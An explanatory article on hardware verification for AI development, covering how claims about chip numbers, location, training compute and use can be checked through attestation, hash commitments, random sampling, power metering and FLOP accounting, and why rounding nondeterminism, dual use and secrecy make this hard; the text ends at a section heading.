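# Hardware verification for AI development: checking claims about chips, compute and memory

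## What claims are made about AI hardware, and what counts as verifying one?

Hardware verification for AI development means checking claims about the machines that train and run AI models: how many chips an organisation owns, where the chips are, how much computation they did and what it was for. AI developers, data-centre operators and governments all make such claims, and outsiders can seldom inspect the hardware themselves. The field borrows from computer security, chip design and arms control. It concentrates on hardware because chips are physical objects, and so are easier to find and count than data and algorithms, which are easy to copy. Production is also concentrated, with a single manufacturer, TSMC, making about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. The same brief acknowledges that even developers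 cannot yet reliably verify much of what goes on inside their own models.

### The machines and their arithmetic

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor specialised for the arithmetic of AI. Examples include Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit), and Google's TPUs. Most of that arithmetic is multiplying and adding numbers with a fractional part. One such operation is a FLOP (floating-point operation), and FLOP/s is the number a chip performs per second. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, puts the peak speed of an H100 at about 10^15 (a million billion) FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. "Compute" is the total amount of computation, counted in FLOP.

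A model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, chips run examples through the model, calculate how far off its output was, adjust the weights to reduce the error, and repeat this thousands or millions of times over weeks or months. Inference means using the finished model, with its weights fixed, to produce outputs. During both, the weights sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is fast memory beside the processor. Seventy billion weights at 16 bits each fill 140 gigabytes, and training needs room for other data too. Large models do not fit in one chip's memory, so engineers split the weights across multiple chips, which exchange results over fast links as they work. Chips linked this way form a cluster.

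### One claim and its six parts

Suppose a developer states that it trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 4,000 chips in 46 days. That makes 184,000 chip-days and, if the chips are H100s, at most 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Real training runs stay well below this maximum because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. Someone checking the developer's statement has to check six separate claims, most of which can be false even if the others are true.

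| Part of the claim | In the example | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The chips exist and are of the stated type | 4,000 H100s | The developer has 3,000, or some are an older model |
| They are where the owner says | One named data centre | Some have moved to another country |
| They are connected as stated | Fast links join all 4,000 | More chips share the network than the developer admits |
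| They did the stated amount of work | 46 days of training | The run went on for 60 days |
| The work was of the stated kind | Training this model on this data | The hours went into a different model |
| Nothing else ran | No other large job | A second model trained in the spare hours |

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, likewise treat the quantity of compute, the configuration of the cluster and its location as separate things to report. Evidence for one part of a claim rarely supports another. A chip may hold a secret key and use it to sign a statement of what it is and what software it has loaded (attestation), but the signature does not show how long the chip then worked. A power meter gives evidence of how much work the chips did, but it cannot confirm on its own that they ran the declared computation. *Can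 Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), a study of such meters, therefore has to assume that they did.

The claim that "nothing else ran" is hard to verify because no record shows directly that something did not happen. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the usual approach, "compute accounting", in which a data centre's operator keeps a register of what its chips did, lets the verifier check it, and then argues that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. The amount of unaccounted time that would allow a violation depends on the rule. If the developer in the example can account for 95 per cent of its chip time, 9,200 chip-days are left over. By Shavit's figures, 6,670 days of an H100 at full speed would cover all the computation behind Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind presented in 2022. A gap of 5 per cent could therefore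 hide the training of a model of that class, though not a second run as large as the declared one.

### Prover, verifier and declaration

The terms "prover" and "verifier" come from computer security. The prover is the company or state whose hardware is being checked. The verifier is the regulator, customer, foreign government or international agency that checks it. The process starts with a declaration, the prover's account of what hardware it has, where it is or what ran on it.

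Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose that organisations declare the large clusters they own and how they use them. The verifier then checks that the declared uses are accurate and within the rules. It also checks that the declarations are complete by looking for undeclared work in known data centres and for undeclared data centres. The scheme covers only "large-scale" activity, meaning thousands of high-end chips working for several months. This threshold spares small users and suits methods that rely on sampling and estimates, which can't easily distinguish a small violation from noise. The example, which uses 4,000 chips for a month and a half, is at or just below the threshold.

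*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines verifiable claims as "falsifiable statements for which evidence and arguments can be brought to bear" on how likely they are to be true. By this standard, which is looser than mathematical proof, a claim about hardware counts as verified when the evidence makes it unlikely enough to be false for the purpose at hand. Baker and colleagues mention 90 per cent confidence as a level that a verifier might accept. Brundage and colleagues also warn that narrow claims are easier to verify than the general ones that people care about more. For example, it is much easier to check that a run used 4,000 chips than to check that the resulting model is safe.

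Shavit also assumes that the prover is a "covert adversary", which may gain from breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. The verifier therefore needs only a high enough chance of detection to deter the prover, even if it misses some false records.

### Commitments

A declaration of what ran would include the model's weights, training data and code, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Most proposals therefore begin with a commitment, which ties the prover to the data as it was at a given moment without revealing it. The prover runs the data, say the weights of the half-trained model on day 20, through a hash function, a public procedure that turns input of any length into a short string. Nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the weights, or find different weights that give the same string. The prover gives the verifier the string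 on day 20 and keeps the weights. If the verifier asks for the weights months later, the prover has to produce exactly the same ones, because changing a single digit would give a different string.

Where the data is easy to guess, a verifier could hash every likely candidate and compare. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a scheme for auditing providers that fine-tune (further train) models for others, guards against this with a salt, 256 random bits that the provider attaches to the data before hashing. For step i of the training, the commitment is

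c_i = BLAKE3(B_i ∥ ω_i)

where B_i is the record of the step, ω_i is the salt, the double bar joins the two, and BLAKE3 is the hash function. Links between successive hashes fix the order of the records as well. The prover need not be the one who computes the hashes. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose devices on the cables between a data centre and the outside world that hash everything passing through. An auditor could later pick any hash and demand the original data, for examination in a secure facility that does not show it to the auditor.

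A prover can commit to false data. The hash proves only that the data has not changed since the prover committed to it, and *ReplayAudit* warns that a valid hash alone does not certify that anyone carried out the computation. Someone still has to open records and test them, for instance by repeating the work.

### Random sampling

Repeating all of it would cost about as much as the original run, so the verifier tests a random sample. If a share p of the records is false, one random check misses the falsehood with probability 1 − p, and k independent checks all miss with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of catching at least one false record is therefore

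P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Cankaya and colleagues give an example in which 0.1 per cent of records are misreported, and 3,200 checks have about a 96 per cent chance of detecting this. The chance does not depend on the total number of records, so the same number of checks works for a million records or a hundred billion. This makes the method practical for very large data centres.

A verifier needs more checks when a smaller share of the records is false. For a 95 per cent chance of detection, it needs roughly 3/p checks, where p is the false share: 29 if one record in ten is false, 299 if one in a hundred is, and 2,995 if one in a thousand is. Even a small sample has some chance of catching widespread cheating. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which applies spot checks to closed commercial AI services, calculates that a customer who tests 10 of 1,000 blocks of computation has about a 65 per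 cent chance of catching a provider that tampered with 100 of them.

All these figures assume that checking a false record always exposes it. If it does so only half the time, p is in effect halved, and the 3,200 checks succeed about 80 per cent of the time instead of 96. The reliability of each check therefore matters as much as the number of checks.

The order of events also matters. *OVIG* (2026), another scheme for auditing training, requires that the prover's commitments be binding and that the sample be selected at random after the prover has made them. A prover who knew the sample in advance could keep the sampled records accurate and falsify the rest. If neither party trusts the other to choose at random, each can commit to a number, both then reveal their numbers, and the sum determines the sample.

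Inspectors can also sample the chips themselves. Shavit proposes that they pick chips at random from the owner's stock, check that each serial number matches the one they requested, and look for signs of tampering. Each chip would also log a hash of the weights in its memory about once every ten days. On these assumptions, inspectors would have to examine 771 chips a year from a stock of 100,000 to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a training run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end.

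### Who wants the answer

Regulators have mostly asked about the amount of compute. US Executive Order 14110, since revoked, required developers to report any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Enforcing such a rule may require only some of the six parts. Four thousand H100s cannot reach 10^26 FLOP in 46 days, even at full speed. A regulator that had confirmed the chips and the dates, and that no other chips took part, could therefore end its inquiry without learning anything about the model. If training exceeded the threshold, the regulator might demand safety tests or withhold approval.

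Export authorities want to know where chips are. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes smuggling on a scale that undermines US export controls and assesses ways to check chips' location. If these checks were reliable, an authority could refuse further licences to a buyer whose chips were not where they should be, and an honest owner could easily show that its own were. The US government has recently begun to ask who uses the chips as well. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that a rule of 16 November 2026 requires overseas data centres that serve companies in countries such as China, Russia and Iran to identify their end users, and imposes additional licensing on chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. UA.News' *US prepares AI chip licensing for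 foreign data centers*, relaying a TechCrunch report on the rule while it was in preparation, put the threshold at a capacity of roughly 750 H100s, less than a fifth of the cluster in the example.

Chip makers also have a commercial interest in how their chips are used. O'Gara and colleagues note that some customers have connected large numbers of Nvidia's gaming GPUs to train AI, which violates the company's terms of service.

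For a cloud customer, the provider is the prover. *TensorCommitments* (2026) describes the general case of a party paying for computation it cannot observe. The provider might answer queries with a weaker model than advertised, or train for fewer rounds than ordered. A customer who could detect this would dispute the bill or leave, and *Trusting What You Cannot See* relies on that threat as a deterrent.

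Rival states want to know whether the other side is keeping an agreement. Baker and colleagues argue that a state may be unwilling to limit its own AI development if it cannot trust others to do the same, since one-sided restraint could leave it at a disadvantage. A state that is reassured can keep its limits in place, while one that finds worrying signs would ask for clarification, then for closer inspection, and might eventually impose sanctions or drop its own limits. States also face the hardest kind of prover to check, a government with its own hackers and power over the companies on its territory.

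### The report of 2020 and its request for academic computing power

The subject in its present form dates from an April 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues, a large group from AI companies, universities and research institutes. AI companies had adopted ethics principles, but outsiders had no good way to tell whether the companies kept to them. The report's remedies included three requests about hardware. One was for security features in AI accelerators, which lacked the protected areas that shield data on ordinary processors. Another was for at least one AI laboratory to measure the computing power behind a single project in great detail. The report described an early form of checking that "nothing else ran", in which an auditor with good figures might notice that an organisation had more computing power than it reported using on a project, and so uncover other work.

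The remaining request from Brundage and colleagues was for governments to fund far more computing power for academics, who have no financial stake in the results. They wanted academics to use it to build open alternatives to commercial models, stress-test local copies of commercial models, run automated tests that themselves need AI, and repeat training runs to check developers' compute figures.

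Governments have partly met that request. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched a pilot of a National AI Research Resource in January 2024. The pilot has supported more than 800 projects, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*. It gained an operations centre in September 2026 but still lacks permanent legal status. In August 2026 NSF announced $100 million for up to ten regional computing hubs and described access to AI infrastructure as "highly uneven" across the country. *Expanding Access to Academic Research*, from the New York Governor's Office, reported the same month that Empire AI Beta, a state-backed computer for university researchers, had come online.

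The stated purpose of these programmes is to support science, and checking industry's claims is at most a by-product. They also don't provide the largest machines. According to FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda*, an NSF official said in January 2026 that the agency "will be priced out of" the very highest end, and it aims for the level below. Repeating the run in the example would take 4.4 million chip-hours, which would cost about $9 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. That is nearly what each regional hub would receive if NSF split its money evenly among ten. Academics can test finished models and rerun modest experiments, but outside checks of the largest training runs still have to rely on evidence from the developer's own hardware.

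## Why is AI hardware harder to verify than conventional computing?

Banks, phone makers and cloud providers can already check some claims about ordinary computers, and proposals for AI hardware borrow heavily from their methods. One method is to run sensitive work in a secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, a walled-off part of a processor whose contents should be safe even from someone who controls the rest of the machine. Brundage and colleagues cite iPhones, which keep face-recognition data in an enclave. Researchers have broken some enclaves, but this usually takes a lot of effort.

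Engineers can also prove mathematically that a small component has a stated property, for example that a program never writes outside its own memory. Industry bodies such as the Transaction Processing Performance Council set standard database tests for checking claims about speed, and have auditors review the results. Most ordinary programs give the same output whenever they run on the same input, so anyone who doubts a result can run the program again, and even one different digit means something is wrong. All these methods work less well on AI hardware, for several reasons.

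### Specialised chips and short product cycles

AI chips still lacked enclaves in 2020, though speed was not the main reason. In one test that Brundage and colleagues cite, training a small image-recognition network inside an enclave took 12.9 minutes per pass through the data, against 12.3 minutes outside it, with a small loss of accuracy. But large models need chips specialised for AI, whose layout may not suit an enclave designed for an ordinary processor. Designers have to rework the security features for each new chip and recover the cost from sales of that chip alone, so the cost per chip is high if the design sells in small numbers or is replaced after a year or two.

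Companies have since made some of this investment. Baker and colleagues list Nvidia, Huawei, Graphcore and Google among those that have built or announced such features, but expect that skilled attackers could defeat the current versions. New features also don't help with chips already in use. The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that sophisticated on-chip verification would take a few years to develop and reach enough of the world's computing power.

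The turnover in chip designs also makes mathematical proof harder, because a proof about one design doesn't apply to the next. Tools such as GPUVerify can prove properties of kernels, the small programs that run on a GPU, but Brundage and colleagues describe a proof covering all the hardware as an ambitious goal.

### One job on thousands of chips

An enclave normally protects one program on one machine. The training run in the earlier example is a single job spread over 4,000 chips that constantly exchange partial results. Valid signatures from all 4,000 would show that each chip had loaded the right software, but the verifier would still need to know which chips shared a network and what data they exchanged.

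The number of hours a chip runs is also a poor measure of how much computation it does. Baker and colleagues report that a chip may run at anywhere from less than 1 per cent to around 90 per cent of its peak speed, depending on the task, the hardware and the programming. Suppose the developer in the example claims that its chips ran at 40 per cent of peak speed when they actually ran at 50 per cent. The training would need only four-fifths of the declared time, leaving 36,800 of the 184,000 chip-days free. At 50 per cent of peak speed, that is enough to train Chinchilla more than twice.

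Standard benchmarks don't solve this problem because they measure how fast a machine does an agreed task, while the verifier wants to know how much of an unfamiliar task it did. Brundage and colleagues reported in 2020 that the MLPerf benchmark was helping to standardise some measurements of inference, but that accounting for training remained especially difficult.

### Many uses for the same chip

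The same chips can train AI models, run finished ones or do scientific calculations unrelated to AI. Cankaya and colleagues consider computing power much more "dual-use" (suited to both harmless and harmful purposes) than fissile material or DNA synthesis equipment. A hall full of H100s is consistent with almost any declared use, whereas weapons-grade uranium at a site declared to have none is a violation.

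Work unrelated to AI needs its own checks, because methods designed for neural networks may not apply to it. Baker and colleagues suggest that owners could move such work to ordinary processors, or agree with the verifier on a separate way to check each kind of program. Exempting all such work would be risky, since a cheater could label a training run as a weather simulation.

Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that the hardest violation to catch may be the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose. If a government used a permitted model for a covert influence campaign, the chips and weights would be the same as in legitimate use, and only the text going in and out would differ. Cankaya concludes that totals such as training FLOP are too coarse to enforce rules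 about how a model is used, and calls for evidence that identifies every pass of data through the model.

Many rules require much less verification. Baker and colleagues point out that a cap on the number of chips a party may own does not depend on how the party uses them. To check compliance with such a cap, the verifier only has to establish that the party has no undeclared clusters.

### Showing that something did not happen

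Signed statements, benchmarks and repeated computations are evidence that a particular event happened. That is enough for a cloud customer checking whether the provider ran the promised model, but not for a verifier who has to confirm that nothing else ran.

A prover that wants to cheat will do so where detection is least likely, so the whole system is roughly as strong as its weakest part. If a verifier would catch 95 per cent of hidden training runs in declared data centres but only 30 per cent of those in secret ones, the prover would use a secret one, and the chance of detection would be about 30 per cent. A prover could also split a violation into two smaller ones, each below the size the verifier looks for. Baker and colleagues propose a safety margin against this, such as setting the threshold for each part at half the threshold for the whole.

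### Secrets and the control of the building

An AI company risks more from an inspection than from a financial audit because the evidence is itself valuable, and anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even a data centre's location or capacity could reveal strategically sensitive information. Some AI companies also offer customers "zero data retention", so the records needed to repeat a computation may no longer exist.

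Baker and colleagues suggest running the checks in a secure facility that reveals as little as a yes or a no. This protects the prover, but a bare "no" gives the verifier little idea of what went wrong. More detail would help the investigation but increase the risk of a leak, since even a few kilobytes could contain a valuable algorithm.

Enclaves are meant to resolve this conflict by letting one party run checks on data that it cannot see. However, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that enclave users have to trust the hardware vendor. A bank may be comfortable with that, but in an agreement between rival states, the vendor may answer to one of the two governments.

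In Cankaya's worst case, the prover is a government working with all its domestic companies. They own the building and can build a copy of the monitoring equipment, then practise attacks on it in secret until one works reliably. The verifier may be just as hostile and use inspections to steal secrets. Cankaya concludes that cameras, sensors or guards will have to protect the equipment for the foreseeable future. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found no consensus on whether hardware could verify claims between states. Experts' views ranged from achievable with two years' work and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

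### Why the same computation gives different results

A verifier can check a computation by repeating it, without trusting the prover's chips. This works best when an honest repeat gives exactly the same answer, but repeated AI computations often don't match exactly because of how computers round numbers.

A computer stores a number with a fractional part to a fixed number of digits and rounds off the rest. The usual 64-bit format holds about 16 decimal digits, which is slightly too few to tell 10^16 + 1 from 10^16. The order of the steps therefore changes the result:

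(10^16 + 1) − 10^16 = 0

(10^16 − 10^16) + 1 = 1

In the top line, the computer rounds 10^16 + 1 down to 10^16, and the 1 is lost. In the bottom line, the two large numbers cancel before the computer adds the 1, so the 1 is kept.

AI chips often use much shorter number formats to save time and memory. In the 16-bit format BF16, the order of addition can change the result even with everyday numbers. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The next number after 1 that BF16 can represent is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Starting with 1 + 0.0016 gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, both orders give the same result.

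A model with 70 billion weights does tens of billions of additions for each token (word or piece of a word) that it produces. The order of these additions depends partly on batch size, the number of requests that the chip processes together. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that GPU software chooses how to divide up the work according to the size of its input. With a large batch, the software may add each long list of numbers from beginning to end. A small batch would leave parts of the chip idle, so the software may cut each list into pieces, add up the pieces simultaneously and then combine the subtotals. For a list of four numbers, the difference is between

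((a + b) + c) + d and (a + b) + (c + d)

Splitting a model across chips has a similar effect. When chips share a sum, each computes a subtotal, so using four chips instead of two changes the number of subtotals to combine and may change the rounding.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* concludes that a language model's outputs for the same input vary because the number of users, and therefore the batch size, keeps changing (quoted in Willison, 2025). A user may therefore get a different answer because of other people's requests at the same moment. This also happens on ordinary processors and Google's TPUs. GPUs do thousands of things at once in no fixed order, but that need not make results vary. In the post's test, a GPU repeated the same multiplication of two large tables of numbers 1,000 times and gave identical results each time. Baker and colleagues add that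 in models that send each input to a few specialised sub-networks, the other requests in a batch can also affect which sub-networks handle it.

The effects can be large. Yuan and colleagues ran four models in 12 set-ups, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts (two or four) and three batch sizes. The models always chose the most probable next token, so there was no deliberate randomness. In BF16, one small reasoning model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition varied across the set-ups with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. In 32-bit arithmetic, neither varied at all on this test. For two models that don't produce long chains of reasoning, the standard deviations of the scores were below 2 points even in BF16.

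Small rounding differences matter most when two tokens are almost equally likely. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In another set-up, it gave "know" 46.64 per cent and "have" 46.65 per cent. Once one word changes, everything after it may change too.

Such flips seem to be uncommon in practice. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that across thousands of queries to OpenAI's commercial service, divergences were sparse and occurred mostly at a few positions in the text. Baker and colleagues believe fairly simple methods could remove every source of variation, and a later section examines how well these work. Without such methods, a verifier has to tolerate some mismatches, and cheating that stays within that tolerance may go undetected.

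### Deterring a prover who wants to stay hidden

No verifier can be sure of blocking every attack by a state that owns the hardware. Cankaya, like Shavit, therefore aims only to deter a covert adversary. In this model, which comes from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, the threat of discovery is enough when

p × C > G

where p is the chance of detection, C is the cost of being caught and G is the expected gain from cheating. If p is 30 per cent, the cost has to be more than 3.3 times the gain. If p is 90 per cent, it only has to be slightly larger than the gain.

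A covert adversary has to escape detection every time, whereas an attacker in computer security usually needs to succeed only once. If a scheme involves ten separate violations, each with a 10 per cent chance of discovery, the chance of detecting at least one is 65 per cent. The verifier can also add independent checks until cheating is no longer worth the risk.

The model's weak point is that C and G both depend on politics. A government would set G very high if it expected secret AI work to bring a decisive military advantage, and C very low if it expected its rivals to respond with a mild protest. The model also doesn't apply to a state willing to break an agreement openly.

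### Fault or fraud?

Being caught also has milder consequences if the prover can plausibly blame a malfunction. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. A record may fail a check because of deliberate evasion, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory, or a mistake in the verifier's own software, and the mismatch may look the same in each case.

Random sampling makes this more serious. If innocent errors affected 0.1 per cent of an honest prover's records, the 3,200 checks in the earlier example would be as likely to raise a false alarm as to catch a cheat. If the verifier ignored mismatches at this rate, a cheater could falsify 0.1 per cent of its records, but treating every mismatch as a violation would soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

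Memory faults alone should rarely be a convincing excuse for a failed check. Baker and colleagues cite two studies that found between about one and thirty memory errors per billion hours of device operation. At the higher rate, 4,000 devices running for 46 days would have about a one-in-eight chance of even one error. These studies date from 2011 and 2015 and cover only memory, so the total fault rate in a modern AI cluster could be much higher. Repeating the computation helps identify random faults, because they are unlikely to recur in the same place. But a bug in the checking software would recur every time and could easily look like fraud.

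Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are typical. The two sides would also agree in advance on a series of increasingly detailed investigations that ends in a finding of either error or malice. For serious suspicions, Baker and colleagues suggest the option of shutting down some or all of the prover's clusters during the investigation. That would stop any violation on those machines, but it would be expensive if the prover were innocent.

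Even clear proof of a violation may not show who was responsible. A cloud provider may have broken the rules itself or been deceived by a customer, and a company may have acted with or without its government's support. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring providers and governments to report violations they could reasonably be expected to notice. Failure to report would then count as a sign of complicity.

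### Large, scarce and easy to count

Despite these difficulties, hardware is easier to monitor than the other ingredients of AI. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that the computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months for a decade, or roughly a millionfold. Developers therefore need large numbers of physical chips, which inspectors can count and governments can withhold. Few companies can make or afford chips in such quantities.

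Baker and colleagues compare several resources by how specialised they are and how much space they take up. Datasets and algorithms take up very little space. Electricity and water have many other uses, and some data centres need hardly any water for cooling. High-end AI chips are fairly specialised and take up a lot of space in large numbers, so a verifier can account for them with less intrusion into unrelated activities. Large AI data centres are hard to hide because they often have their own electrical substations or stand next to power plants.

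This advantage depends on size. At about 700 watts each, 100,000 H100s draw 70 megawatts before cooling, but the 4,000 in the example draw only 2.8 megawatts and would be much easier to overlook. Owners could also spread their chips over many sites or rent capacity in another country. As chips and algorithms improve, developers need fewer chips to reach a given capability. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that verification could prevent the development of any particular capability indefinitely. They see its role as monitoring the most advanced models, so that others have time to prepare defences before the same capabilities spread.

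## How are processing power and training compute counted?

Inspectors can count chips, but many AI rules apply to the amount of computation the chips do. Developers usually estimate this amount, either from the model's design or from the hardware used and how long it ran. The European Commission (2025) accepts both methods in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models.

### Counting from the model

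For a typical language model, the training compute C is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. The 6 comes from the arithmetic for a single token. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. If the 70-billion-parameter model in the running example trained on 15 trillion tokens, then

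C ≈ 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

A token counts toward D each time the model processes it. One model in the Commission's worked examples processed the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so its D is about 10 trillion.

The formula leaves out some of the computation, mainly the step in which the model compares each token with others in the same text. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared the formula with a detailed calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6 per cent less than the detailed figure of 4.06 × 10^25.

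Mistakes about what N means or what counts as an operation can be much larger. Some models send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, so for these N should include only the parameters each token uses. A model with 700 billion parameters that uses 70 billion per token therefore has the same count as the example. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, warns in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* that some measuring software counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. Chip makers count them as two, so a developer who mixed the conventions could report half the true figure.

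### Counting from the chips

The other method multiplies four numbers:

C = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve on average. In the example, 4,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s run at 40 per cent for 46 days of 86,400 seconds each:

C = 4,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 46 × 86,400 ≈ 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP

This is within about 1 per cent of the first result.

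Chips and dates are fairly easy to establish, but utilisation is not. Erben and colleagues give a usual range of 20 to 60 per cent for training language models. In 46 days, the 4,000 chips would do 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP at 20 per cent utilisation and 9.5 × 10^24 at 60 per cent.

An example in the European Commission's guidelines suggests how far off an assumed utilisation can be. A language model with 1 billion parameters took 370,000 H100-hours to train, which the guidelines convert to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP by assuming 50 per cent utilisation. By the formula 6 × N × D, that much compute would require about 108 trillion tokens, three times the highest count for any other model on the Commission's list. Either the chips ran well below 50 per cent utilisation, or the hours included work that the formula leaves out.

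The close match between the two results in the running example is also weaker evidence than it looks. Engineers often calculate utilisation by measuring how many tokens the cluster processes per second, multiplying by the operations per token and dividing by the peak speed. A hardware count that uses this figure already contains the model count, so the two will agree even if the developer has misstated the number of tokens. For an independent check, the verifier needs to learn the utilisation some other way.

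### How chips are rated

*FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a guide to compute accounting, gives Nvidia's rating for the H100 as 989 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit BF16 format, which is close to the round figure of 10^15. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, but it applies only when half the weights are zero in a fixed pattern, a shortcut most training can't use.

A chip's rated speed also depends on the number format. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. If the 4,000 chips in the example ran at 40 per cent of their 8-bit peak, they would do about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in 46 days, twice the declared amount. A verifier who knows the chips, the dates and the utilisation therefore still needs to know the format. If a chip uses several formats and the verifier can't separate them, Erben and colleagues recommend assuming the shortest one, which may overstate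 the total.

Memory limits how much of its peak speed a chip can use. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM, so the example's 140 gigabytes of weights need at least two chips. Its memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor, is about 3.35 terabytes per second. To run at peak speed, the chip has to do about 300 operations for every byte it reads. When a model answers a single user, the chip does only about one operation per byte, because it uses each two-byte weight for one multiplication and one addition. It therefore runs at well under 1 per cent of peak. Training gets much closer to peak because it processes thousands of tokens together and reuses each weight many times.

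US export controls set performance thresholds for restricted chips (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Since October 2023 the main measure has been total processing performance (TPP), the peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. For an H100 at 16 bits, this is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, far above the main threshold of 4,800. At 8 bits the chip is twice as fast but the numbers are half as long, so the score stays the same.

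A second measure, performance density, divides TPP by the area of the chip in square millimetres. It covers smaller chips that have a TPP below 4,800 but that a buyer could combine in large numbers. The US Commerce Department added memory bandwidth to the rules for finished chips in January 2026, when it began to consider some sales to China case by case. To qualify for this review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, which pairs the H100's processor with faster memory, meets both conditions. All these ratings describe what a chip can do at best, so an export authority can calculate them from a data sheet without knowing how the buyer uses the chip.

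### Which work belongs in the total?

A project involves much more computation than its final training run. Engineers try out ideas, abandon failed runs, generate artificial training data and test the result. The European Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, but its guidelines make several exceptions. Suppose the developer in the example also did the following:

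| Extra work | Added FLOP | Does the Commission count it? |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculated all intermediate results during training to save memory | 2.1 × 10^24 | No |
| Abandoned a first attempt halfway and kept only the lessons learnt | 3.15 × 10^24 | No |
| Had a 70-billion-parameter model write 30 trillion tokens, and trained on the best 3 trillion | 4.2 × 10^24 | Yes, unless the data is public |

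Under the Commission's rules, the total is 10.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just over the EU threshold of 10^25. Counting everything gives 15.8 × 10^24, and counting only the final run gives 6.3 × 10^24.

Whether to count recalculation is the simplest of the three disputes. During training, a chip has to keep intermediate results until it adjusts the weights. If memory is short, the chip can discard them and compute them again later, which takes up to two extra operations per parameter for each token. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, argues for leaving this work out because it only saves memory and doesn't make the model more capable. The Forum would also leave out abandoned versions, because they add nothing directly to the final model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) objects that such exclusions let developers manipulate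 the count. A developer could label part of a real training run as an abandoned experiment. The paper proposes counting all the compute that a project uses.

Even people who broadly support the exclusions disagree about whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data. Erben and colleagues would prefer not to, since developers can reuse the data for many models and an auditor may be unable to tell it from human writing. But they acknowledge that the EU AI Act names synthetic data generation among the activities that count. The guidelines follow the Act by counting compute for private synthetic data, including rejected samples, but they exempt publicly accessible data.

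Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that score well, also doesn't fit the basic formula. Writing an attempt takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and learning from it takes another six. If the model writes eight attempts and learns from one, each token it learns from takes 22 operations per parameter. This kind of training is becoming more important. Erben and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used roughly 20 per cent of its R1 model's training compute on the later stages of training.

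The gains from such training can be out of proportion to the compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which had extra training in reasoning and more time to think. With a small amount of additional compute, the score on a set of hard science questions rose from 48 to 77 per cent. A correct FLOP count can therefore be a poor guide to which of two models is more capable.

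Precision raises a similar problem. The Commission and the Frontier Model Forum count every operation equally, whether the numbers are 8 bits long or 32. This keeps the count simple, and the Forum argues that capability depends mainly on the number of operations. But a developer who switches to shorter numbers can do twice as many counted operations with the same chips, while the TPP measure used for exports would not change.

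### Thresholds in law

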